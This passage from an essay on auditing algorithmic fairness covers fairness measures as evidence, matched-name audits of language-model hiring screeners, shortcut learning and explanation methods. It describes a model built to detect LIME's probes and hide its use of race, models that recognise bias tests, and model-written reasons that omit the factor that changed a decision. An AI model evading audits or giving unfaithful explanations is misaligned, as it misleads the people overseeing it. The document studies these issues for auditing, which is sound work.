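Fleisher treats all the fairness measures as potential evidence. Violating one can be evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying one can be evidence that it is fair, but further facts may cancel or outweigh either. He compares this to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence against a suspect even though murderers can wear gloves and a thief could have used the suspect's knife.

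The account makes only a few general assumptions about evidence. What counts as evidence depends on what people already know, later discoveries can defeat it, and its strength depends on how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. An auditor should therefore first use the moral principles that apply to the task and the known facts about its social setting to work out what results a fair system would produce there. The actual results can count for or against the system only after this is done.

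Fleisher's example is a credit score that people use to judge whether they can repay a loan. A fair score should be equally informative for Black and white users, so miscalibration would be evidence of bias. If the groups' repayment rates differ, a fair and calibrated score will have unequal error rates. An auditor who knows this should expect a gap in false positive rates and not treat it as evidence of unfairness.

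Evidence can be undercut or rebutted. It is undercut when someone learns that it has no bearing on the question. Suppose that among applicants with an admission score of 7, 60% of the Black students and 70% of the white students go on to graduate. This difference looks like evidence that the score is biased until one learns that the college designed the score to redress past discrimination. Evidence is rebutted when stronger evidence points the other way. Lisa's coat on the rack suggests that she is in the office, but a reliable colleague's statement that she is out is stronger evidence.

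The counterexamples to necessity and sufficiency don't undermine this account. In a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro, a court offers free anger management counselling to defendants flagged as being at high risk of violence. More men than women receive it unnecessarily, and this seems fair. Someone who knows that flagged defendants are offered help has no reason to expect a fair system to have equal false positive rates, so the gap isn't evidence that this one is unfair.

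Incompatible measures can also provide evidence at the same time. Fleisher argues that calibration is some evidence that COMPAS is fair, but that the gap in false positive rates outweighs it, because detaining people who pose no risk is much worse than giving judges uneven information.

This is hard to reconcile with the credit score example. Base rates differ in both examples, so even a tool that treats equal risks equally would probably show a gap in false positive rates. The gap matters more when people may be detained, but such a tool is no less likely to produce it. Fleisher can reply that he is judging the whole justice system, since he attributes the difference in rearrest rates to oppression and expects that the rates would be equal in a just society. The gap may then be good evidence of injustice somewhere, but it is weak evidence that the score adds to it. The charity has to say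 whether it is alleging that injustice exists or that the score makes it worse.

Fleisher also warns against improving a fairness measure without reducing the unfairness it is evidence of. The city could close the gap by flagging another 114 of group B's sound applications at random, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 17.1%. But 114 more people would then face needless checks, and nobody in group A would be better off.

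### Could each measure be necessary in its own context?

Contextualists try to keep the measures as necessary conditions for fairness by limiting each to certain uses. Michele Loi and colleagues, for example, argue that fairness requires equal error rates for Black and white pupils in a school programme that gives money to pupils who would otherwise drop out.

Fleisher keeps the same task but supposes that the school wants to help Black pupils in particular, to redress past wrongs. More of them will receive money they didn't need or that doesn't keep them in school, so their false positive rate will be higher, but he considers the programme fair. An auditor who didn't know the school's aim would still be right to treat the gap as evidence of unfairness. Fleisher's other version, in which every pupil gets the money, doesn't work as a counterexample because the false positive rate would be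 100% in both groups.

A contextualist could say that the new aim creates a new context. Fleisher thinks this makes the theory ad hoc, since every counterexample would require a finer division of contexts. He also objects that contextualists conclude there are several kinds of fairness in order to defend some statistical measures of fairness, when only a moral argument could justify that conclusion. He presents these as preliminary reasons to prefer his account. The school example also assumes that affirmative action is fair, which he accepts while acknowledging that others don't.

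On a more modest view, a gap always makes a system somewhat less fair, even if other considerations can outweigh it. Fleisher replies that very different processes can produce the same numbers, and that the wrong lies in things like discrimination or disrespect. Hedden's coin example supports him, because the predictor in it doesn't seem even slightly unfair.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

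Fleisher assigns no probabilities, but a simple calculation shows what his account implies. Suppose the charity initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the tool is biased, meaning that it holds group A to a stricter standard. Suppose also that a biased tool would show a gap in false positive rates with probability 0.9. How much seeing a gap should change the charity's belief then depends on how often a fair tool would show one.

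| Probability that a fair tool shows the gap | Calculation | Belief in bias after seeing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42) | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) | 0.30 |

The 0.27 is 0.3 × 0.9, the probability that the tool is biased and shows the gap. The other number in the brackets is 0.7 times the probability in the first column. In the last row, the gap is equally likely whether or not the tool is biased, so the charity learns nothing from it. If the recorded base rates of 30% and 10% are correct, the city's case is close to that row. If caseworkers recheck the labels and find that the true base rates are the same, the case may move towards the first row.

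To estimate the probability that a fair tool would show a gap, an auditor can simulate a tool that applies one threshold to both groups and count how often a gap appears. The estimate also depends on a moral judgment about what a fair tool would do, and the people the tool affects may disagree with the city about that. The starting belief about whether the tool is fair could come from the record of similar tools, though people will disagree about which tools are similar.

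People with different starting beliefs can come to agree. Suppose the vendor thinks the probability that the tool is biased is 0.05, and the charity thinks it is 0.6. Both accept that a biased tool would produce a gap with probability 0.9 and a fair one with probability 0.1. After seeing the gap, the vendor's probability rises to 0.32 and the charity's to 0.93. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise them to 0.81 and 0.99. A second measure calculated from the same table would not be independent, because the formulas tie the error rates together.

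If the vendor instead thinks that a fair tool would show the gap with probability 0.85, its belief rises only from 0.05 to 0.053. More findings of this kind would hardly help. The two sides would do better to look for a test on which they expect a fair and a biased tool to differ, such as comparing applications just above the threshold, and to write down their predictions before seeing the result.

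They may also agree on a probability but disagree about what to do. A probability of 0.39 could justify paying caseworkers to recheck 200 applications, but it would be a poor basis for telling a court that the tool discriminates.

### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues look for a principle that fits the cases better than equal error rates do. They describe a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence, while prosecutors charge Black people even when the evidence is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the jury convicts 20 of 100 innocent white defendants, all facing strong evidence. It convicts 40 of 100 innocent Black defendants facing equally strong evidence, and none of another 100 facing weak evidence. The jury is plainly biased, but the false conviction rate is 20% in both groups because the weak cases lower the rate for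 Black defendants from 40%.

Their alternative is causal equal protection:

P(conviction | do(group = 1), do(innocent)) = P(conviction | do(group = 0), do(innocent))

P stands for probability, and 1 and 0 for the two groups. The "do" means imagining that a variable is set to a value, regardless of what would normally have caused it, and following the effects. An ordinary comparison of false positive rates compares innocent people in the two groups as they are, with all the differences between the groups. The causal version compares an innocent person's risk of conviction if they belonged to one group with their risk if they belonged to the other.

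Holding innocence fixed in this way removes any influence that runs through actual guilt. Suppose discrimination in hiring makes people in a minority poorer, and poverty leads some of them to crime. More people in the minority may then leave fingerprints at crime scenes, but a court that relies on fingerprints is responding to what they did. Di Bello and colleagues call fingerprints diagnostic evidence, because the crime caused them. A court that treats low income as a sign of guilt uses predictive evidence, which raises the risk of conviction for innocent people in the minority who are poor because of discrimination. This violates the principle even if the court never considers anyone's group.

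The principle can also require using group membership. If segregation makes innocent Black people more likely to live near crime scenes, witnesses will place them there more often. Di Bello and colleagues propose that the court give such testimony less weight against Black defendants, to offset the effect of segregation.

Applying this to the city's tool takes much more knowledge than calculating error rates. An auditor has to know which recorded features group membership influences and how strongly, which features cause faulty applications and which result from them, and how the tool uses them. For example, a mismatch between the declared rent and the lease results from the fault, while irregular working hours may cause it. If group A has more irregular hours because employers discriminate, flagging people for irregular hours makes the tool more likely to flag careful applicants from group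 A. The tables of decisions don't include this information, and different assumptions about the causes can fit the same tables.

It is also unclear what it means to change someone's group while keeping everything else about them the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether race and sex can be isolated in this way. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that being steered towards or away from mathematics is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in some societies. If so, an auditor can't treat a degree in mathematics as a separate effect of sex.

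Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far the principle extends beyond trials. Benefit screening resembles a trial because the fault already exists when the tool is run. A tool like COMPAS has no diagnostic evidence to use, because the offence it predicts hasn't happened yet. Fleisher's school would also violate the principle by deliberately favouring Black pupils, so anyone who thinks its programme is fair would have to amend the principle.

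### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, now doubts that algorithms are the right thing to call fair or unfair. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the officials who use a score and the institution that set its purpose. He writes that the algorithm's statistics alone have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes".

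He cites research on bail in Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after judges began to receive risk scores. Within a county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this difference.

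Narayanan also thinks the focus on fairness diverts attention from whether a tool works. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can predict job performance. When journalists tested one video interview tool, digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses raised an applicant's score. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still waste every applicant's time. He calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", because employers already use these tools to avoid fixing poor hiring methods.

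This objection is strongest against the view that a measure defines unfairness. Narayanan still regards error rates as meaningful diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, which is close to Fleisher's position. He also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several improvements, though he considers such successes rare. For example, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool that had raised concerns about its effect on people from poorer neighbourhoods.

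Measuring fairness doesn't have to distract from whether a tool works, as long as auditors report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them. A tool that flags applications at random has equal error rates in both groups, but those rates show what share of faulty applications it misses. Comparing only how often the tool flags each group doesn't require knowing which applications are faulty, and it can't reveal what share the tool misses.

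The problem raised by the Kentucky result is harder to solve with better statistics about the tool. If the city office that serves most of group A takes six weeks to clear a wrong flag and the other office takes one, people in group A will wait longer for their money even if the tool's error rates are equal. To detect this, the charity would have to record how long each flagged applicant waits and at which office.

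## Testing with inputs that differ in one respect

All the charity's figures come from real applicants, and group A differs from group B in income, housing and many other ways. If the city lets the charity submit test applications, the charity can remove these differences with a matched-input test, which changes one feature of an input and compares the outputs before and after the change. For example, if the tool's inputs include the applicant's name, the charity could test whether a name common in group A makes a flag more likely.

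### Building the pairs

1. The charity chooses the feature to change, here the name, and lists many names typical of each group. With only one name per group, it could mistake the effect of that particular name for an effect of the group.
2. It takes 1,000 old applications and makes two copies of each, one with a name from each list. It also changes anything that would contradict the new name, such as an email address, and uses a program to check that the copies are otherwise identical.
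3. It picks the names at random and shuffles the order of the copies, so that neither depends on what an application contains.
4. It sends each copy separately, with the same settings. If the tool can give different answers to the same input, the charity also sends some copies twice to measure that variation.
5. It compares the two decisions in each pair and tests whether the differences favour one group more often than chance would explain.

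Both copies report the same rent, income and household, so the two sets of applications contain the same faults and have the same base rate. The charity doesn't need to know that rate or have any correct labels. If the tool systematically flags one set more often, it must be using the names. It may have learned to do so because names predicted faults in the training data, even among applications with the same income and rent, but the charity can't tell from this test whether they did.

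In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants got at least a 4 more often. Neither difference could show bias, because the applicants may have differed in their qualifications. To hold qualifications constant, the researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and had models rate those. They also asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the race or gender intended.

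The analysis has to compare scores for different names on the same applications. In a side experiment for *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of their requests, and applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. In that subset, Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

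### Experiments with job applications

Activist research in the 1940s and 1950s was a forerunner of the housing studies of the 1970s. Vecchione and colleagues describe it as a way of drawing public attention to discrimination before civil rights laws existed. The later résumé tests with changed names are called correspondence experiments, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the best known. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The gap was 1.6 points after they adjusted for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives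 the gap in the same experiment as 2.1 points, without mentioning an adjustment.

An auditor can submit two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name and compare the program's decisions, because a program can judge each copy without any record of the other. An employer who received both copies would probably notice.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose the tool makes the same decision on both copies in 940 of the charity's 1,000 pairs. In 40 of the remaining 60 pairs, it flags only the copy with a group A name, and in the other 20 it flags only the copy with a group B name. The net gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

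McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs that differ. If the name had no systematic effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction. Here it is 400/60, or 6.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give a p-value of 0.014. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

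Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the tool flagged 210 of the copies with group A names and 190 of the others. If these were 2,000 unrelated applications, the margin of error would be 3.5 points instead of 1.5, and the charity couldn't rule out chance.

A statistically clear effect can still be small. The tool flags group A 20 points more often than group B among real applicants, so a name effect of 2 points could explain only a small part of that gap. If 100,000 pairs were tested, and 350 differed in one direction and 250 in the other, the p-value would be far below 0.001, but the gap would be only 0.1 points. If the charity tested 50 pairs, and six differed in one direction and one in the other, the gap would be 10 points (12 − 2), but the p-value would be about 0.13.

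The net gap can also hide an effect. If 250 pairs differed in each direction, the gap would be zero even though the decision changed in half the pairs. The charity should report both counts, along with how often the tool's decision changes when it gets the same copy twice.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Companies now use language models to screen applicants, and some face legal challenges. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

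All the audits in the table used matched versions of applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details about real companies. Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates instead of hiring decisions.

| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applications in eight versions, eight models | Moderately higher ratings for women, and generally for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
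| Karvonen and Marks | Real résumés with company details, three commercial and four open models | Interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 pairs per model, 14 models | One model favoured white names by 2.1 points, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, four showed no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 hiring profiles under 40 names, five models | No gap that survived correction for multiple tests |
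| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions, five models | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, was the model that favoured white names in Gao and colleagues' audit. It gave a callback only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. These proportions are close to those in the charity's example, but the audit had 24 times as many pairs, so the 95% interval is much narrower, from 1.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

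A model's release date alone doesn't predict the direction of its bias. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction has reversed between generations of models, probably because of changes in the last stages of training. But their only older model is GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to women and minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of it, and they also set different tasks. Gao's team asked for a yes or no on entry-level jobs, while Gaebler's asked for a written summary and several ratings of would-be teachers.

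Other audits also disagree about which gender the models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how well their text matches a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women even when the résumés and instructions were in Japanese.

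### Why the audits disagree

Some of the apparent conflict between the audits arises because they measured different outcomes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire the female version of a résumé as the male version, yet some recommended paying the woman about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for the man. An audit that measured only hiring or only pay would have missed half of this pattern, so the lower salary estimates for women in Keita and colleagues' audit are compatible with the higher callback rates in Gao and colleagues'.

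Names are also imperfect signals of race, because they convey education, income and citizenship too, and a model may not pick up the intended signal. Keita and colleagues therefore added affiliations and languages to the résumés. Four models then identified the intended group almost every time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered that the group couldn't be determined.

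Adding more signals makes it harder to tell which one matters. Keita and colleagues' male versions also had different descriptions, such as "technical lead" where the female version had "people manager". Some employers would consider that difference relevant to the job. In a separate experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the descriptions and the name lines, which included titles and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested. The male name line had a detectable effect in only four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The headline figure of 1.0% to 2.8% therefore includes the effect of the descriptions as well as any effect of a man's name.

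Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both have. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, than when it had none. Another model rated a well-qualified candidate higher when the résumé had a name of either kind.

The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a request for a hiring email. Gaebler and colleagues tried several rewordings, including an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and the pattern persisted. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect of wording either.

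Scoring applicants one at a time may also give different results from ranking them side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when scoring and penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and didn't find it. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for 36 tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. However, they allowed ties, and the earlier reversal may depend partly on forcing models to choose.

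When the applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them as tied every time. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. This doesn't show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those fairness tests just as often. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix stronger and weaker applications and balance the names across them. The models then spontaneously mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of cases.

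Realistic detail can matter more than any of these choices. Karvonen and Marks first used simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small, an open model, went from favouring Black applicants by 2 points to favouring them by 11. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written reasons, even for 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the signal changed.

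Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and newer models, so their null result may reflect progress in the models or the lack of realistic detail in the prompts. To learn how its own system behaves, an employer should test it with the instructions, job advertisement and company description it actually uses.

### The bookshelf in the background

A matched-input test can expose a bad tool without comparing protected groups. One example is the video interview tool that Narayanan mentions, which comes from the Munich start-up Retorio and produces a personality profile. Journalists at a German public broadcaster tested it in 2021. According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), they made several hundred clips. An actress gave the same answers in the same style in different outfits, and producers digitally altered recordings of other people, changing one factor at a time. Inverse's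 *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the tool rated one man as much more conscientious and less neurotic when a bookshelf or art was added behind him. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the developers said the software analysed voice and speech.

The man's personality was the same in both clips, so the journalists could tell that at least one of the two profiles was wrong without knowing what he was really like. Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That may be true, but it only shows that the software could share the faults of human interviewers. The accounts differ on glasses, which raised scores according to Narayanan but made the actress seem less conscientious according to Inverse. Either effect would make the profile a poor measure of personality.

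Rhea, Markey and colleagues report in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* that a résumé's format and a link to a profile page can influence the personality scores that hiring tools produce. The charity could run a similar check by changing only the reference number on an application. If the city's decision changes, the tool has made a mistake on one of the copies, and the charity can show this without deciding which groups to compare.

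### Can a name stand for race or sex?

The charity changed names, but it may want to report the effect of belonging to group A. Some legal reasoning encourages this step. Phenomenal World (2019) reports that the computer scientist Judea Pearl cited an American court ruling in support of his causal account of discrimination. The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race but everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that audit studies rely on this idea and that many people consider them the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

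Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. If race partly consists in how a society treats people, nobody can change only a person's race, as in her and Hu's example of the mathematics degree. Two résumés that differ only in the name may then describe people of different ability, since one applicant may have overcome more obstacles to get the same job.

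Kohler-Hausmann's objection would remain even if someone could isolate race. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. We can't derive that judgement from a causal effect. We need an account of the social practices that make up the categories and a moral theory of what is fair, given what those categories are.

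A common reply is that the test changes the signal the decision-maker receives and measures the effect of that signal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers of causation, who define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. The reply works well for software because a program that reads text receives no other information about the applicant, and the auditor knows exactly which characters changed. Keita and colleagues accept this limit and treat their results as evidence of sensitivity to the combined cues. They do not claim to have isolated the effect of race or gender.

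Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that people often equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment, and this objection still applies here. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black names to be as unacceptable as one for white names, because a screener should treat identical résumés equally. Someone who thinks the same résumé represents a greater achievement for a Black applicant could accept the measurement and still defend a small preference. Testing more pairs wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what employers owe applicants. The charity can avoid part of the problem by reporting that "names common in group A make a flag more likely" and then citing the law or principle that forbids this.

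### What a null result leaves open

A tool that never reads the name would treat both copies alike in all 1,000 pairs, yet it could still treat members of group A unfairly because of other features. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. It would pass a name test, but this would give only "limited assurances". When they removed such signals from their real applications, the differences between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from what remained.

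Details other than names can also affect a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College membership can also signal prestige or region, so this comparison isolates race less well than a change of name does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work showing that dialect alone can lead models to make racist decisions. The charity should therefore repeat its test with features such as district and irregular working hours, although some of these may be legitimate evidence of a fault.

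How much a null result means also depends on how small an effect the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting known disparities in their medical triage data. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but their estimates for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For hiring, they collected enough extra rankings to rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions.

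Even a sensitive test of every input covers only one step in hiring. Vecchione and colleagues point out that correspondence experiments usually stop at the callback and so miss discrimination in the interview. These experiments also miss discrimination in who sees the job advertisement.

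## Why a good test score may not show that a system works

The charity has to suspect a particular feature to run a matched-input test. The vendor may reply more generally that the tool was right about most of the applications in a test set, a collection of old cases it had not trained on. This score is good evidence only if whatever made the tool right about the old cases is also present in the new ones.

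Suppose the test set contains 1,000 applications, of which 200 are faulty. When a caseworker passes a file to a specialist, the city gives it a new reference number beginning with 9. Caseworkers passed on 150 of the faulty applications and 20 of the sound ones. A tool that used only this digit would classify 930 applications correctly, or 93%, compared with 84% for the city's actual tool. But the city screens applications before any specialist has seen them, so no new application has such a number, and the tool would pass all of them, including the faulty ones.

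The digit is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the test data for the wrong reason. A 2022 tutorial by Riezler and Hagmann describes a related problem called circularity, in which the input features include the measurements that define the label. If "faulty" meant only that the declared rent differed from the lease, and the file contained both figures, the tool would learn that rule. It would get a nearly perfect score but be useless for applications submitted without a lease.

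### Wolves in the snow and X-rays from two hospitals

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, as a demonstration. They used 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 machine learning students ten of the classifier's outputs. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier. After the researchers showed them which parts of the pictures had influenced it, only three did.

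Medical researchers have run into the same problem by accident. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

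Ranking the X-rays only by which of the first two hospital systems they came from would have given an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, so much of the first score could have come from recognising hospitals. The network had probably learned something about pneumonia as well, since recognising the first two systems would not have helped it in the third.

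*Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) describes similar findings about software for detecting COVID-19. The software scored nearly perfectly on X-rays from familiar sources, but it relied on cues such as the markers for a patient's left and right sides.

### Testing at another site or without the cue

An auditor can test the system on data from another place, where the shortcut may be absent. But a worse result there doesn't prove that the system used a shortcut, because some measures change with the base rate. Suppose a neighbouring city adopts the tool, which again catches 60% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If only 5% of applications there are faulty, the tool flags 30 faulty and 95 sound applications in every 1,000. Precision falls from 60% to 24%, although the tool is just as good at telling faulty applications from sound ones.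 The result could also be worse because caseworkers in the second city define "faulty" differently.

A good result at a second site can mislead too. If both cities renumber the files they send to specialists, a tool that uses the first digit of the file number will do well in both. The auditor should choose a site that differs in the way they are worried about, so they need to know how each site produced its data.

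A more direct check is to remove the suspected cue. The charity could delete the reference numbers from the test applications and run the tool again. Researchers can also remove the information a system is supposed to use. Maguolo and Nanni did this with collections of chest X-rays that others had used to develop COVID-19 detectors. They blacked out the middle of each image, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. These classifiers scored about as well as ones trained on complete images, so a high score on those collections did not show that a classifier had learned anything about lungs.

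The tool may still depend on a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change the score. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to any application that has either a number beginning with 9 or a date of specialist review, and 0.2 to all others. Applications that went to a specialist have both. Deleting either one leaves the score at 0.8 because the other is still there. An auditor who removed one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the tool uses neither.

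A large drop is also ambiguous, because a picture with a black square may be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone. To check this, the auditor can cover an equally large but irrelevant area and compare the two drops. The auditor can also retrain the model without the cue, but this produces a different model from the one the city uses.

### When explanations don't match the model

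Ribeiro and his co-authors used an explanation method called LIME to show the students what had influenced the wolf classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by hiding parts of a picture, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts these outputs from the parts left visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the parts with the largest coefficients.

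The formula only approximates the model, and it depends on how the model treats the altered copies. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a classifier that used only race to predict whether real defendants would reoffend. It could usually recognise LIME's altered records, because these combined facts in ways that real records rarely do, and for those it used a harmless feature instead. As a result, LIME's explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature rather than race.

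Explanations can also be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive. Some methods highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Several methods still highlighted much the same outlines. The pictures looked plausible because they traced the object's edges, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

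A language model's written reasons have the same weakness. In the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, the models never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the signal of either one changed the decision. The charity should treat an explanation as a suggestion about what to test. If the explanation mentions the reference number, the charity can change the number and see whether the tool's decision changes.

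### Training on shuffled labels

Testing a model at another site requires collecting data there first. Wadduwage and colleagues propose a check that needs only the original data. It is meant for medical research, where thousands of images may come from only a few patients or strains of bacteria. Images of the same strain tend to look alike, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can score well just by recognising the strain and recalling its label.

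Wadduwage and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which putting neighbouring images from the same scan into both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by up to 30%. They also cite a review by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found 294 papers in which information had leaked from the test data into training, through duplicates and in other ways.

To check a model that is supposed to recognise antibiotic resistance, a researcher would proceed as follows.

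1. Train and test the model with the true labels, and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels "resistant" and "susceptible" among the strains, so that all images of one strain still share a label.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels, and test it against the same shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment of the labels, or a large random sample of them.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of all assignments, including the true one, that give at least the accuracy recorded in step 1.

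If resistance has visible signs, the models should learn the true labels more easily than almost any shuffled set. If they do equally well with shuffled labels, they are probably just recognising strains, and their original accuracy is not evidence that resistance is visible.

Wadduwage and colleagues applied the test to two public collections of bacterial data, one of microscope images and one of Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light.

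| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance, from images | 72% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Telling two species apart, from images | 77% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Which of two antibiotics to use, from spectra, simple network | 75% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| The same task, improved network | 78% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Methicillin resistance, from spectra, simple network | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

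The accuracies are all between 72% and 80%, but the p-values range from 0.001 to 0.8. The highest accuracy has the highest p-value, because eight of the ten possible ways of labelling the strains gave at least 80%. A high p-value can also come from a weak model. In the two results for choosing an antibiotic, the simple network missed a signal that the improved one found in the same spectra.

The methicillin task included only two resistant strains and three susceptible ones. There are ten ways to choose which two of five strains to call resistant, so the p-value could never fall below 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wadduwage and colleagues got high p-values for all three networks they tried, and interpret this agreement as showing that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. It is safer to conclude only that the accuracies provide no evidence of such a sign, because five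 strains are too few for this test to detect one at the 0.05 level, however clear it is.

A low p-value doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose every picture of a wolf shows snow. Shuffling the labels among the animals breaks the link between "wolf" and snow as well as the link between "wolf" and the animal's shape. Models trained on the shuffled labels would do worse than a model that only detects snow, so that model would pass the test.

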